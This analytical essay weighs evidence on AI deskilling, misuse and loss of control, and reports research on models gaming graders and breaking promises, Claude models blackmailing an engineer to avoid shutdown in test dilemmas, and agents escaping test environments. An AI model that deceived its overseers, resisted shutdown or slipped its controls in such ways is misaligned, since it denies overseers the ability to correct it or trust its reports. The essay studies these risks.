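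Better AI doesn't automatically solve this. The share of work that goes out with a mistake in it is

AI's error rate × the share of its errors that the reviewer misses.

Suppose AI gets 10% of cases wrong and a skilled reviewer misses a fifth of the errors. Then 2% of the work goes out wrong. If a better model gets only 5% wrong but a less skilled reviewer misses half the errors, the figure rises to 2.5%. But if AI improves until it gets only 1% wrong, the result is better than the original 2% even if nobody checks the work. So the loss of checking skill matters most while people rely on AI that still needs checking. It matters for longer where a single mistake can be disastrous, as in aviation, and where people need to know whether an AI system is doing what they asked.

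*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) analyses the problem as one of investment. Human skill is most valuable in the cases AI can't handle. As AI improves, those cases become rarer, so workers get less practice at the work their employer keeps them to do.

A person who can't check an answer can still ask someone who can, unless everyone has stopped learning. In a model that Kallel and El Louadi examine, Daron Acemoglu and two colleagues suppose that people who work through a problem also add a little to what everybody knows, for instance by publishing the solution. Kallel and El Louadi's simplified version is

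next year's shared knowledge = (1 − δ) × this year's + λ × effort,

where δ is the share that becomes outdated or forgotten each year and λ is how much a unit of effort adds. The stock settles at λ × effort ÷ δ, so if people permanently made a third less effort, shared knowledge would eventually fall by a third. AI that learns from this knowledge would then get worse too.

The model's prediction depends on how much people cut their effort as AI becomes more accurate, which nobody has measured. Questions on Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers, fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT appeared, but programmers may have been solving the same problems in private. The model also wrongly assumes that AI adds nothing to shared knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi give the example of AlphaFold, whose predictions of protein structures are available to biologists everywhere.

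### Whether AI replaces the reasoning itself

Kallel and El Louadi say that earlier tools stored or transmitted the results of thinking, while AI is the first tool to offer a substitute for "the inferential step itself". If that were true, people would lose the protection they had with earlier tools, because they would no longer do the reasoning themselves.

Some earlier technologies did more than store information. A calculator carries out the steps of long division that a pupil would otherwise have to work through, and a navigation system compares routes and picks one. The narrow range of each tool protected people's skills. A pupil who no longer had to do long division moved on to algebra, where the calculator was much less useful. A chatbot can also do the algebra, and much of what the pupil would learn after it.

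Calculators couldn't do most of the reasoning, so people still had to, but AI has made it optional unless somebody requires it. People seem to keep thinking when they expect to need the result. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, the students knew that a test was coming and that their payment depended on how well they did. Of those who used AI, 61% worked with it as a tutor, and only 9% mainly had it do the work. Liu and colleagues' second experiment paid participants the same however they answered, and 61% of those with AI used it mainly to get answers.

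The design of a tool can encourage this, as GPT Tutor did by giving hints. But a pupil who wants the answer can open another chatbot, so a well-designed tutor mainly protects those who use it willingly or under supervision. Tools for professionals are moving toward requiring less thought. Shen and Tamkin's programmers had to type questions to a chat assistant, and some spent minutes thinking about what to ask. People using an agent that does the entire task need to think much less, and Shen and Tamkin expect them to learn even less from it.

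Employers could insist on practice. Shell requires early-career staff to frame a problem before they use AI on it, according to a Boston Consulting Group survey cited in *Managing the Human Fallback*. About half of the business leaders surveyed said they already saw skills declining. A firm that makes its juniors work without AI gives up output now for a skill they may take to a competitor, though the chance to learn may help it recruit them. The 2013 rule applied to all US airlines, so none of them faced this choice alone.

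## Whether misuse will stay containable

Criminals and terrorists have found a use for nearly every important invention, and so far societies have coped. Few people want to hurt strangers on a large scale, fewer still also have the skill to do it, and defenders usually adapt after the first attacks. Adapting can have drawbacks. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that terrorists' use of dynamite led the American government to expand its surveillance.

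These protections multiply together:

successful attacks = people who want mass harm × share of them with the skill × share of attempts that defenders miss.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction if it were easy, whatever the penalty. At one in a million, the world has about 8,000 such people. As an invented example, suppose that one in 10,000 of them has the skill and that defenders stop half of all attempts. We should then expect 0.4 successful attacks. If AI raised the share with the skill to one in 100, we should expect 40, a hundredfold increase without anyone becoming more violent. Defenders would then have to stop 199 of every 200 attempts to get back to 0.4.

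### Two cases from the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Governments had the best methods almost to themselves until 1976, when two researchers published one that anybody could use. American officials feared that criminals would use it too. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) describes how the White House responded in 1993 with the Clipper Chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while the government kept a copy of every key. A computer scientist found a flaw in the design a year later, and the plan collapsed. The government also restricted exports of strong encryption, but by September 1999 it had dropped nearly all of those limits.

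Nobody had shown by then that the danger was small. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* attributes the outcome to the commercial argument that giving the state the keys would hold back American technology firms abroad. Kehl and colleagues, who favour encryption, think events have proved its defenders right. But the officials were partly right too. Drug gangs did buy encrypted phones, and extortionists now encrypt their victims' files and demand payment for the key. Police found other ways to read encrypted messages. In 2020, French and Dutch officers broke into EncroChat, a phone network popular with criminals, and read millions of them.

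Encryption turned out well largely because it is a defensive tool, and as more people used it, they all became harder to rob. That makes it a weak precedent for AI systems that can break into other people's computers.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is a better test of whether lack of skill protects people, because it had plenty of money and a leader who wanted to hasten the apocalypse. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* recounts that the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, and put a man with doctoral training in virology in charge of its biological programme. From 1990 the cult made tonnes of liquid that it believed to be deadly and sprayed it around Tokyo from trucks, but nobody is known to have fallen ill. One member reportedly fell into a tank of the liquid and nearly drowned, but was otherwise unharmed.

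The cult did succeed in making a nerve agent, which it released on the Tokyo underground in March 1995. The attack killed thirteen people and injured more than 5,500 (Zanders, *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*). Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led the team that questioned the cult's former leaders for *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011). He explained the difference in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011): growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", while a trained chemist can follow a recipe.

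Bleek finds "both comfort and concern" in the cult's failure with biological weapons. The cult would probably have failed at several later stages even if it had got past the first. But much of the failure came from bungling, which another group might avoid, and repeated failure didn't discourage the cult from trying again.

*A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that prominent Americans predicted a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. No terrorist attack on the scale they feared has happened. The worst biological attack since then, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an American army laboratory that worked on defences against biological weapons. If so, he was one of the few people both able and willing to carry out such an attack.

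### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom says we have "just been lucky" not to draw one, and he doesn't credit our caution or wisdom.

The main example in Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" is nuclear weapons. Only nine countries have them because the material is so hard to produce, which physicists could not have known before they did the research. If anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass, governments could have tried to ban physics or confiscate glass. But the secret would have got out, and a few hundred people would always have been willing to destroy a city.

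Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless policing and international cooperation become far stronger than they are now. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity or a halving of world output that lasts more than a decade.

A weapon that does more damage per use can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to make. If five moderately skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a disease that killed billions, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably be gone within a few years.

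A long run of white balls, or safe technologies, doesn't rule out a black one, or a catastrophic technology. If one ball in 200 were black, a hundred draws would still contain no black ball 61% of the time, and the next hundred would contain at least one 39% of the time. People can also see some differences between technologies beforehand, which Bostrom illustrates by imagining balls whose texture gives a clue to their colour. The safety of the bicycle and the zip fastener is then very weak evidence about the safety of a technology that makes it easier to alter viruses.

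The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, proposes a rival "Friendly World Hypothesis", that we are extremely unlikely to find a technology that makes catastrophe easy to trigger. He held something like this view for most of his life but now has doubts. One argument for it is that if catastrophe were easy to trigger, chance would have triggered it already. Nielsen answers that chance produces very few of the possible arrangements of matter, while a person who understands the subject can go straight to the dangerous ones. He also observes that the danger depends on more than the laws of physics. For example, whether a new germ starts a pandemic depends partly on how well people's immune systems can already fight it, so a society can act to reduce the danger.

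The hypothesis is also weak because it doesn't specify a technology or a date, so no number of safe inventions could refute it. Bostrom doesn't say whether it is true, only that it would be unreasonable to be confident it is false. That is enough to undermine an argument for safety that rests on the record alone, but it is no reason to think AI is the black ball.

Many readers object most to Bostrom's remedy. He thinks that general protection against cheap weapons of mass destruction would require watching everyone all the time, and he calculates that at $140 per person a year this would cost less than 1% of world output. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts for the sake of argument that some discoverable technology would by default destroy civilization, but denies that worldwide surveillance would help. Bostrom himself warns of "turnkey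 totalitarianism". Readers can reject surveillance and still accept that the world is vulnerable to such a technology.

The urn metaphor also leaves out that some inventions protect us from others. Bostrom therefore recommends speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, so that defences arrive first. How well this works depends on the offence-defence balance, or whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more.

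### When more effort helps the defender

People often talk as if a technology favoured one side permanently. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that the advantage can change sides as both spend more. Their simplest example is a program with ten undiscovered flaws. An attacker and a defender search for them separately, and the defender repairs whatever it finds. If the attacker finds A flaws and the defender finds D, the number that the attacker can still use is on average

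A × (10 − D) ÷ 10.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

When an attacker and a defender have each searched software only a little, they mostly find different flaws, so more searching by both gives the attacker more flaws to use. Once the defender has found most of the flaws, hardly any are left for the attacker. Better search tools for both sides have the same effect as more searching, so AI could make software less secure for some years and then more secure than it has ever been. Security starts to improve sooner if both sides use similar tools, because they will then tend to find the same flaws.

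This holds only if there are a limited number of weak points and a defender who covers one is safe there. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence meets the first condition, and they leave attacks with germs to future work. Their example also assumes that programmers add no new flaws in the meantime, and the table assumes that attacker and defender make equal effort. If the attacker finds all ten flaws and the defender finds only five, the attacker can use the other five, twice as many as in the table's worst row. A school or small hospital with no security staff may be in this defender's position.

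Kapoor and Narayanan argue that software has already been through one such transition. For years, programs that anyone can download have searched for flaws automatically, for instance by feeding in strange data until something breaks, on a scale no human could match. Defenders gained more from these programs than attackers did, partly because defenders know their own systems better and have fuller access to them. On this view, language models are the next improvement in a long series. The comparison holds for finding flaws, but an AI agent can also do much of the work that follows, such as writing the attack and moving through the victim's network. The older tools mostly left that work to skilled people.

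### AI's own alarms

Warnings about AI misuse have a short track record. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it withheld the full version for fear that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full one in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. People have made fun of this caution ever since, but scammers and propagandists did start using language models once better ones existed. In May 2024, OpenAI reported on five covert influence campaigns that had used its models and found that none had gained a meaningfully larger audience as a result. OpenAI had correctly predicted how people would try to misuse language models but expected it too soon, and propaganda has done less harm than feared.

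Before the 2024 elections, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. That January, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. Later studies found little sign that such fakes had mattered. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 cases of AI-made political content from around the world. Half were not meant to deceive, and cheap editing without AI could have achieved much the same effect in the rest. The Alan Turing Institute in London counted 27 pieces of AI content that went viral during the British, French and European elections and found no evidence that they had changed a result.

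Making lies easier to produce changed little because there were already plenty of them, and people mostly believe and share what suits their existing views. Persuasion in conversation may work differently. In an experiment published in *Nature* in 2025, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, several times the usual effect of a television advertisement. The participants had agreed to talk to the chatbot, which most voters might not do. But the studies of 2024 covered fake pictures and recordings far more than conversations like these.

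Anthropic gave a more specific warning in April 2026, when it limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to a few dozen organisations that build or maintain important software. The company said that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in a security-focused operating system for 27 years. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts, though nobody was defending the network. Mozilla then fixed 271 flaws that the model had found in its Firefox browser.

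This head start, like the date repairs before 2000, makes it hard to judge the warning by its outcome. However, the claim about the model's ability was true, whereas the fears about GPT-2 were more speculative. Kapoor and Narayanan call the programme important but insufficient.

### Attacks so far

Attackers are already misusing current AI models. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model to try to break into about thirty organisations. The attackers got into a small number of them, and Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. Some of the passwords Claude listed as found didn't work, so people had to check its results.

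In February 2026, Amazon described how an attacker with limited technical ability had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 network security devices in over fifty countries within about five weeks. The attacker exploited weak passwords rather than unknown flaws, and moved on when a target was well defended. AI had let one person or a small group work on the scale of a much larger team, but ordinary precautions still stopped them.

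Both reports come from companies that sell AI or security, and they cover only attackers who were caught. Still, they fit the arithmetic of the ten flaws fairly well. So far, AI seems to have done more to increase attacks on people who neglect their defences than to defeat good defences.

Finding a software flaw protects a hospital only if someone installs the fix. In May 2017, the WannaCry worm disrupted about a third of England's NHS trusts, although Microsoft had published a patch two months earlier. A published fix also helps attackers find the flaw. AI can shorten the time they need to exploit it, while the hospital still has to test the update on its scanners.

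### Novices in the laboratory

Danzig's distinction between recipes and hands-on skill suggests that, in biology, AI should help beginners a great deal with written questions and much less with lab work. Most of the evidence so far supports this.

Early studies found that AI gave little help even with written plans for a biological attack. In 2024 the RAND Corporation asked small teams to plan one, some with a language model and some with only the internet, and expert judges found no significant difference between the plans. By May 2025, Anthropic had found in a small trial that participants with its newest model scored about two and a half times as high on a similar task as those without it, and it tightened the model's safeguards. In a 2026 study by researchers at Scale AI and SecureBio, beginners with AI answered difficult biology questions about four times as accurately as beginners without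 it. Those with AI also beat experts on three of the four question sets that experts also attempted.

A trial of laboratory work found no clear benefit from AI. In summer 2025, the research organisation Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with AI or with only the internet. Over eight weeks, they attempted harmless tasks that require practical virology skills. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4. The uncertainty range was 0.7 to 2.6, so AI could have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

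This is the best evidence that the barrier Aum met still exists, but the trial tested models from mid-2025, and models have improved a great deal since. Attackers also don't have to be beginners, and the trial didn't measure how much AI would help someone like the cult's virologist, who had relevant training but not quite the right kind.

If the skill barrier weakened, biosecurity would depend more on its defenders than software security does, and those defenders are slower. A software company can patch millions of computers overnight and restore lost files from backups. The first Covid vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to approval, which was a record. They then had to be injected person by person, and they couldn't help people who had already died. Defenders also have no short list of possible germs to work through, so they may never reach the point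 at which more effort favours them.

Some defences, such as cleaner indoor air and outbreak monitoring, work against many germs at once. Kapoor and Narayanan also recommend stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA and closer tracking of dangerous materials. These two measures make an attack harder whether or not the attacker has a chatbot. They resemble the controls on enriched uranium, though biological materials and equipment have many more legitimate users.

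### Results that would change the assessment

For software, the most useful evidence would come from well-maintained systems. The argument that defenders will eventually gain the advantage would be much weaker if attackers with little skill began breaking into organisations that install security updates promptly, or if each new round of AI-assisted searching found as many serious flaws in the same programs as the last. It would be stronger if the number of serious flaws found fell steadily, or if there were evidence that hospitals and schools were getting the updates too.

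For biology, someone should repeat the Active Site trial with current models, and include people with some training as well as beginners. If participants with AI completed the whole series of tasks several times as often as those without, lack of skill would no longer be a good reason for confidence. If two or three further generations of models still made no difference in the lab, it would be a stronger reason than it is now. Authorised testers could also try to get suspicious orders past DNA suppliers and publish how often they succeeded.

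A real plot would be stronger evidence than any trial, even if it failed. Aum's harmless spraying went unrecognised for years, and police tested their samples from it only after the attack on the underground. If investigators found that AI had solved a problem that would otherwise have stopped a group like that, it would be a mistake to count the case as a false alarm because nobody had died. All of this assumes a human attacker. If an AI system caused harm on its own, no person would have to want that harm, so the scarcity of murderous people would be no protection.

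## Whether people will stay in control of AI

In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", the robots rise up and kill every human but one. Nothing like that has happened in the century since. Most earlier machines needed an operator, and engineers often designed them to stop without one. A train's brakes, for example, come on if the driver collapses and lets go of the dead man's handle. If a machine did go wrong, somebody could switch it off, and it wouldn't resist because it had no aims of its own.

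Firms and governments are harder to shut down than machines, and people have never fully controlled them. But firms needed workers, and governments needed taxpayers and soldiers, so both had to keep people reasonably willing to cooperate. People could therefore lose control either to AI systems they can't stop or to institutions that no longer need them because AI can do their work.

### When machines outran their operators

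On 6 May 2010 an American fund manager used a program to sell futures contracts worth $4.1 billion. The program set its pace by the volume of trading, regardless of price. Other firms' programs bought the contracts and resold them to each other within seconds, which raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. The Dow Jones index was soon down about 9% on the day, and a few shares sold for a penny. The recovery began when the Chicago exchange's computers automatically paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Exchanges later cancelled the trades at the most extreme prices, and regulators introduced similar pauses for individual shares.

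This "flash crash" ended well because the market had a built-in pause, the exchanges could reverse much of the damage, and none of the programs tried to keep trading. Stopping a machine can still be hard when nobody understands what it is doing. In August 2012, new software at the trading firm Knight Capital began sending orders by mistake. The staff took about 45 minutes to stop it and made things worse with one attempted repair, and the firm lost more than $400 million.

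AI agents already weaken some of the old protections. They can work on a task for hours with little supervision, and companies like them partly because they need fewer operators. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) goes much further, arguing that AI more capable than any human would very likely pursue goals, and the wrong ones. Nobody has built such a system, so experiments on existing models can make this prediction more or less plausible but can't settle it.

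### The successor species

Someone who expects AI to have goals may think that past inventions are the wrong comparison. Alexander compares AI instead to the human lineage, in which he counts about a dozen more intelligent species that wiped out their predecessors. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* he uses this comparison mainly to show that base rates can't settle the matter, and he calls trading competing comparisons "reference class tennis". He also imagines a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth, and nobody would be reassured that no such ship has ever killed anyone.

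The fossil record doesn't support a figure of 100%. In several of the transitions, one population probably evolved into another, so no one was displaced. Where two species did live side by side, they could overlap for a very long time. *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* shared part of East Africa for nearly half a million years, and *Homo erectus* survived in Java until roughly 110,000 years ago. Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, after modern humans had spread into Europe, but researchers still disagree about how much competition, climate and small numbers each contributed. Neanderthals also interbred with modern humans, and most people outside Africa inherited about 2% of their DNA from them. The record therefore shows only a handful of fairly clear replacements, all within the human family tree, and no proven case of deliberate extermination.

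Using Alexander's class also requires that the cause of the replacements apply to AI. The most likely cause is competition between animals that needed the same food and territory and had evolved to survive and multiply. AI doesn't need food, and nobody has bred it to reproduce. The most important difference is that developers choose what to train an AI system to do, whereas Neanderthals couldn't influence what modern humans were like. How much this helps depends on how reliably training produces what developers intended. Some competition remains, since companies and armies will keep the systems that win them business or battles, and data centres need land and electricity.

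The comparison with other species is better evidence about control than about extinction. Gorillas have survived and pet cats live comfortably, but people decide how much forest the gorillas keep and whether the cats breed. This example isn't encouraging, though it is the only one we have of a species so much more capable than the rest. But people often control other people who know more than they do. Ministers direct physicists, and patients can dismiss their surgeons. They can turn to laws, courts and rival experts, and no physicist or surgeon is powerful enough to ignore all of these. We can't learn from counting extinct species whether similar arrangements would work on AI.

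### Losing control without a revolt

Čapek's robots had to rebel because humans were still in charge. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose control without a rebellion or a particular moment when it happens.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people influence institutions largely because institutions need them. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, an online commentary on their paper, says the system needs to keep people around "to do the work", but only for now. As AI does more of the work, firms employ fewer people and leave more decisions to AI. A government that taxes AI companies instead of wages has less reason to keep its citizens content. AI also produces more and more of what people read and watch, which may make it harder for them to agree on resistance. Each change makes the others easier, and each can look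 sensible to whoever makes it, because a firm that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose business to one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to stop this process, and they say nobody has a plausible plan for stopping it.

Governments that live on oil revenue offer an imperfect historical test of what happens when a state depends less on its citizens' work and taxes. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to go with less democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and in 2011 reported no such effect. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore outlast some of the dependence on citizens that helped create them, though Norway still needs most of its citizens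 to work.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a detailed reply, accepts that wages could disappear but denies that humanity would then lose its economic power. People would own the data centres, so if AI systems earned nothing, all income would go to human owners. If AI systems did earn wages, competition might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax whatever was left. As customers, human owners would also decide what culture was worth producing. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would have strong reasons to prevent their own displacement, and well-aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably does what people intend, could warn them of it. The reply therefore predicts a dangerous concentration of power among people. It gives a rough guess that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than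 either extreme concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Most people might find that outcome hard to distinguish from disempowerment. Suppose, with invented figures, that wages make up 60% of a country's income, and that the poorer half of the population earns 25% of the wages and owns 2% of the capital. That half receives

0.25 × 60% + 0.02 × 40% = 15.8%

of all income. If wages fall to 5% of income, its share falls to about 3%. Human beings still own everything, but half of them have very little to bargain with.

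Ownership also protects people only while courts enforce it and owners understand what their agents are doing. An investor who accepts every suggestion from an AI adviser has perhaps little more than formal control. In a section that argues the other side, the same reply describes a scenario of this kind, in which people prefer assistants that flatter them and play down long-term dangers, and few want the truthful advice available to them.

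A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argues that corrigible AI, which lets people correct it, would solve the problem. It would help a great deal if the people authorized to correct it represented everyone else. But a perfectly obedient system would also carry out a firm's decision to stop employing people.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that might improve them. Societies in these scenarios slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although people have often resisted or redirected new technologies. Jedlička borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. He expects protest, counter-protest and countries choosing different paths, and thinks that the expectation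 of very advanced AI could itself set off serious conflict before the technology arrives.

The forecast should include opposition, but how much it can achieve depends on when it comes. Strikes work because employers lose money when nobody works, so people whom no employer needs can't strike effectively. They could still vote and protest, but people would be wise to do so earlier, while employers still need their labour. Gradual change gives people time to notice a problem but doesn't ensure that they act quickly. Leaded petrol did its damage gradually, and the United States took about fifty years to begin removing it.

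### Ordinary safety engineering

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep control of AI with methods that engineers mostly already have. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and requires no scientific breakthrough.

Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay describes some of the methods. Auditors assess a system before its release and at intervals afterwards. Monitoring alerts a person when a running system departs from its expected behaviour. The principle of least privilege gives a program access only to what its job requires, so an assistant that answers billing questions can't change the payroll. Against fraudulent emails, Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on defences outside the AI system (spam filters, safer browsers and trained staff), because any AI system that can write honest emails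 can also write dishonest ones.

Layered defences can be very safe even if each layer is mediocre. If three checks each miss 10% of failures, and miss them independently, only one failure in a thousand gets through. If they all miss the same failures, one in ten gets through. Engineers can often treat checks as roughly independent, because a bridge doesn't behave differently when somebody inspects it. But in 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars had software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers had noticed higher emissions when they measured exhaust on ordinary roads. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, but the worry about AI is that training might produce similar behaviour by accident.

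The AI Futures Project agrees that control belongs in any safety plan. In its scenario, a mediocre control system helps humanity survive. The project accepts that control might work indefinitely on AI that stayed weak and seldom acted on its own, but it expects AI to become much more capable than that. Control would then mainly give people time to find something better. To explain why, the project borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, that a good password will probably protect you from an ordinary criminal but nothing will protect you from Israel's intelligence agency. The project would therefore rather make sure that AI never wants to defeat its overseers.

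Both sides can agree that a well-monitored AI system is under control today. Their disagreement would be easier to test if each side named a level of AI ability at which it expects control to still work, or to have begun to fail.

### What training teaches a model

Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and an automated grader scores the results. The model may learn to do what its developers want or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both kinds of model behave the same way.

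Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed. They took earlier and later versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training and made two copies of each. Using invented documents, they taught one copy that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and taught the other the reverse. Both copies then faced coding tasks in which they had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and finishing the task.

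| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two copies grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also tended to follow the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or developers in trivial matters, such as the style of quotation marks.

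When the later version believed that the grader valued honesty, it kept its promise more often than the earlier one. Such a model is easy to steer as long as competent graders are watching. People have much less reason to trust it when nobody can judge its work, which will happen more often if people lose the skill to check it. The experiment relied on false beliefs and models without safety training, so it doesn't show how often a released product would behave this way. But it weakens the evidence from good behaviour under supervision, since a model that acts only to satisfy its grader would behave well too.

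Safety training comes on top of this, and it has already failed once when circumstances changed. In tests that used fictional dilemmas, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this mainly to a gap in the safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations. That was enough while people mostly chatted with the models, but not once the models could use software tools to act for themselves.

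Kutasov and colleagues then gave one of these models, Claude Sonnet 4, different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in three such dilemmas.

| Extra training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of the same | 1% |
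| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own, with 1/28 as much text as the row above | about 1% |

Direct training on similar dilemmas improved the score on this test but not on separate, broader audits. Training on the advice examples improved both, although those examples were much less like the test. Other experiments trained models on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and on stories about AI behaving admirably. In one case, this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Models seem to generalize better from explanations of why an action is right than from examples of the action alone.

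These results come from older models, and a model might also recognise an audit as a test. Anthropic did train Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the blackmail test, and the model almost never resorted to blackmail there. But Kutasov and colleagues found that it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. Better training is evidently possible, but a good score on one test is weak evidence that the training has worked. Narayanan and Kapoor would say this is why they rely on control instead.

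### Safe because it is weak

*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) discusses recent cases at OpenAI and Anthropic in which AI agents left their test environments and reached other organisations' systems. According to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), both companies have since reported slowing down some of their training to improve safety. This is some evidence that developers still notice faults and respond to them.

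Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models "low", up from "very low" previously, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's case relies partly on a track record of its own, arguing that experience with its earlier models suggests the current ones are unlikely to have severe undetected faults. The company lists as a limitation that a model's abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". If a severe and pervasive fault had gone undetected, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

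Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this case for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic had the level of risk right, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but did neither.

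A risk that is low because models are weak differs greatly from one that is low because safeguards are good. Suppose a catastrophe requires a system that can cause one, tries to, and gets past its safeguards. In this invented example, two firms start with the same risk.

| | Firm with weak models | Firm with strong safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Model is able to cause a catastrophe | 0.1% | 50% |
| It tries | 20% | 1% |
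| Safeguards fail | 50% | 2% |
| Overall risk | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Overall risk once ability reaches 90% | 9% | 0.018% |

The two firms would probably have equally clean records until the models improved, so no one could tell from the first firm's record that its risk was about to rise 900-fold. If METR's reviewers are right about why the risk has been low, the good record of today's AI can't be assumed to hold for more capable systems, because developers are working to remove the limitation that produced it.

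*Will AI Harm Us?* (Skorburg, 2026) makes a similar argument about reliability. Today's agents can do far more than they can do dependably, and Skorburg thinks this gap protects us from an AI takeover for now. But customers want dependable agents, so the gap won't last forever. Skorburg expects people to close it mostly by rebuilding their work around AI, and worries more about this than about a rebellion. Rebuilding work around AI is also how gradual disempowerment might begin.

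Nobody knows how long the limits on ability will last. Bensinger and colleagues point out that within a year, AI went from never winning a Go match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. AI forecasters, by contrast, have matched expert teams but not clearly beaten them. METR's reviewers again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November after much fuller access to the company's data. But they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research, which could make the remaining limits disappear sooner.

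The argument that people will stay in control of AI is weakest on measurement. Cotra says there are no settled methods for telling whether increasingly powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to put a confident upper bound on the risk even a few months ahead. Good scores on alignment tests are weak evidence of alignment when training may have taught a model only to do well on the tests.

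Stress tests of safeguards would provide a more useful record. Testers could assume that a model is capable and uncooperative, and check whether the auditing, monitoring and restricted access that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would still contain it. If these kinds of safeguards passed for several generations of increasingly capable models, we would have reason for confidence that didn't depend on the models being weak.

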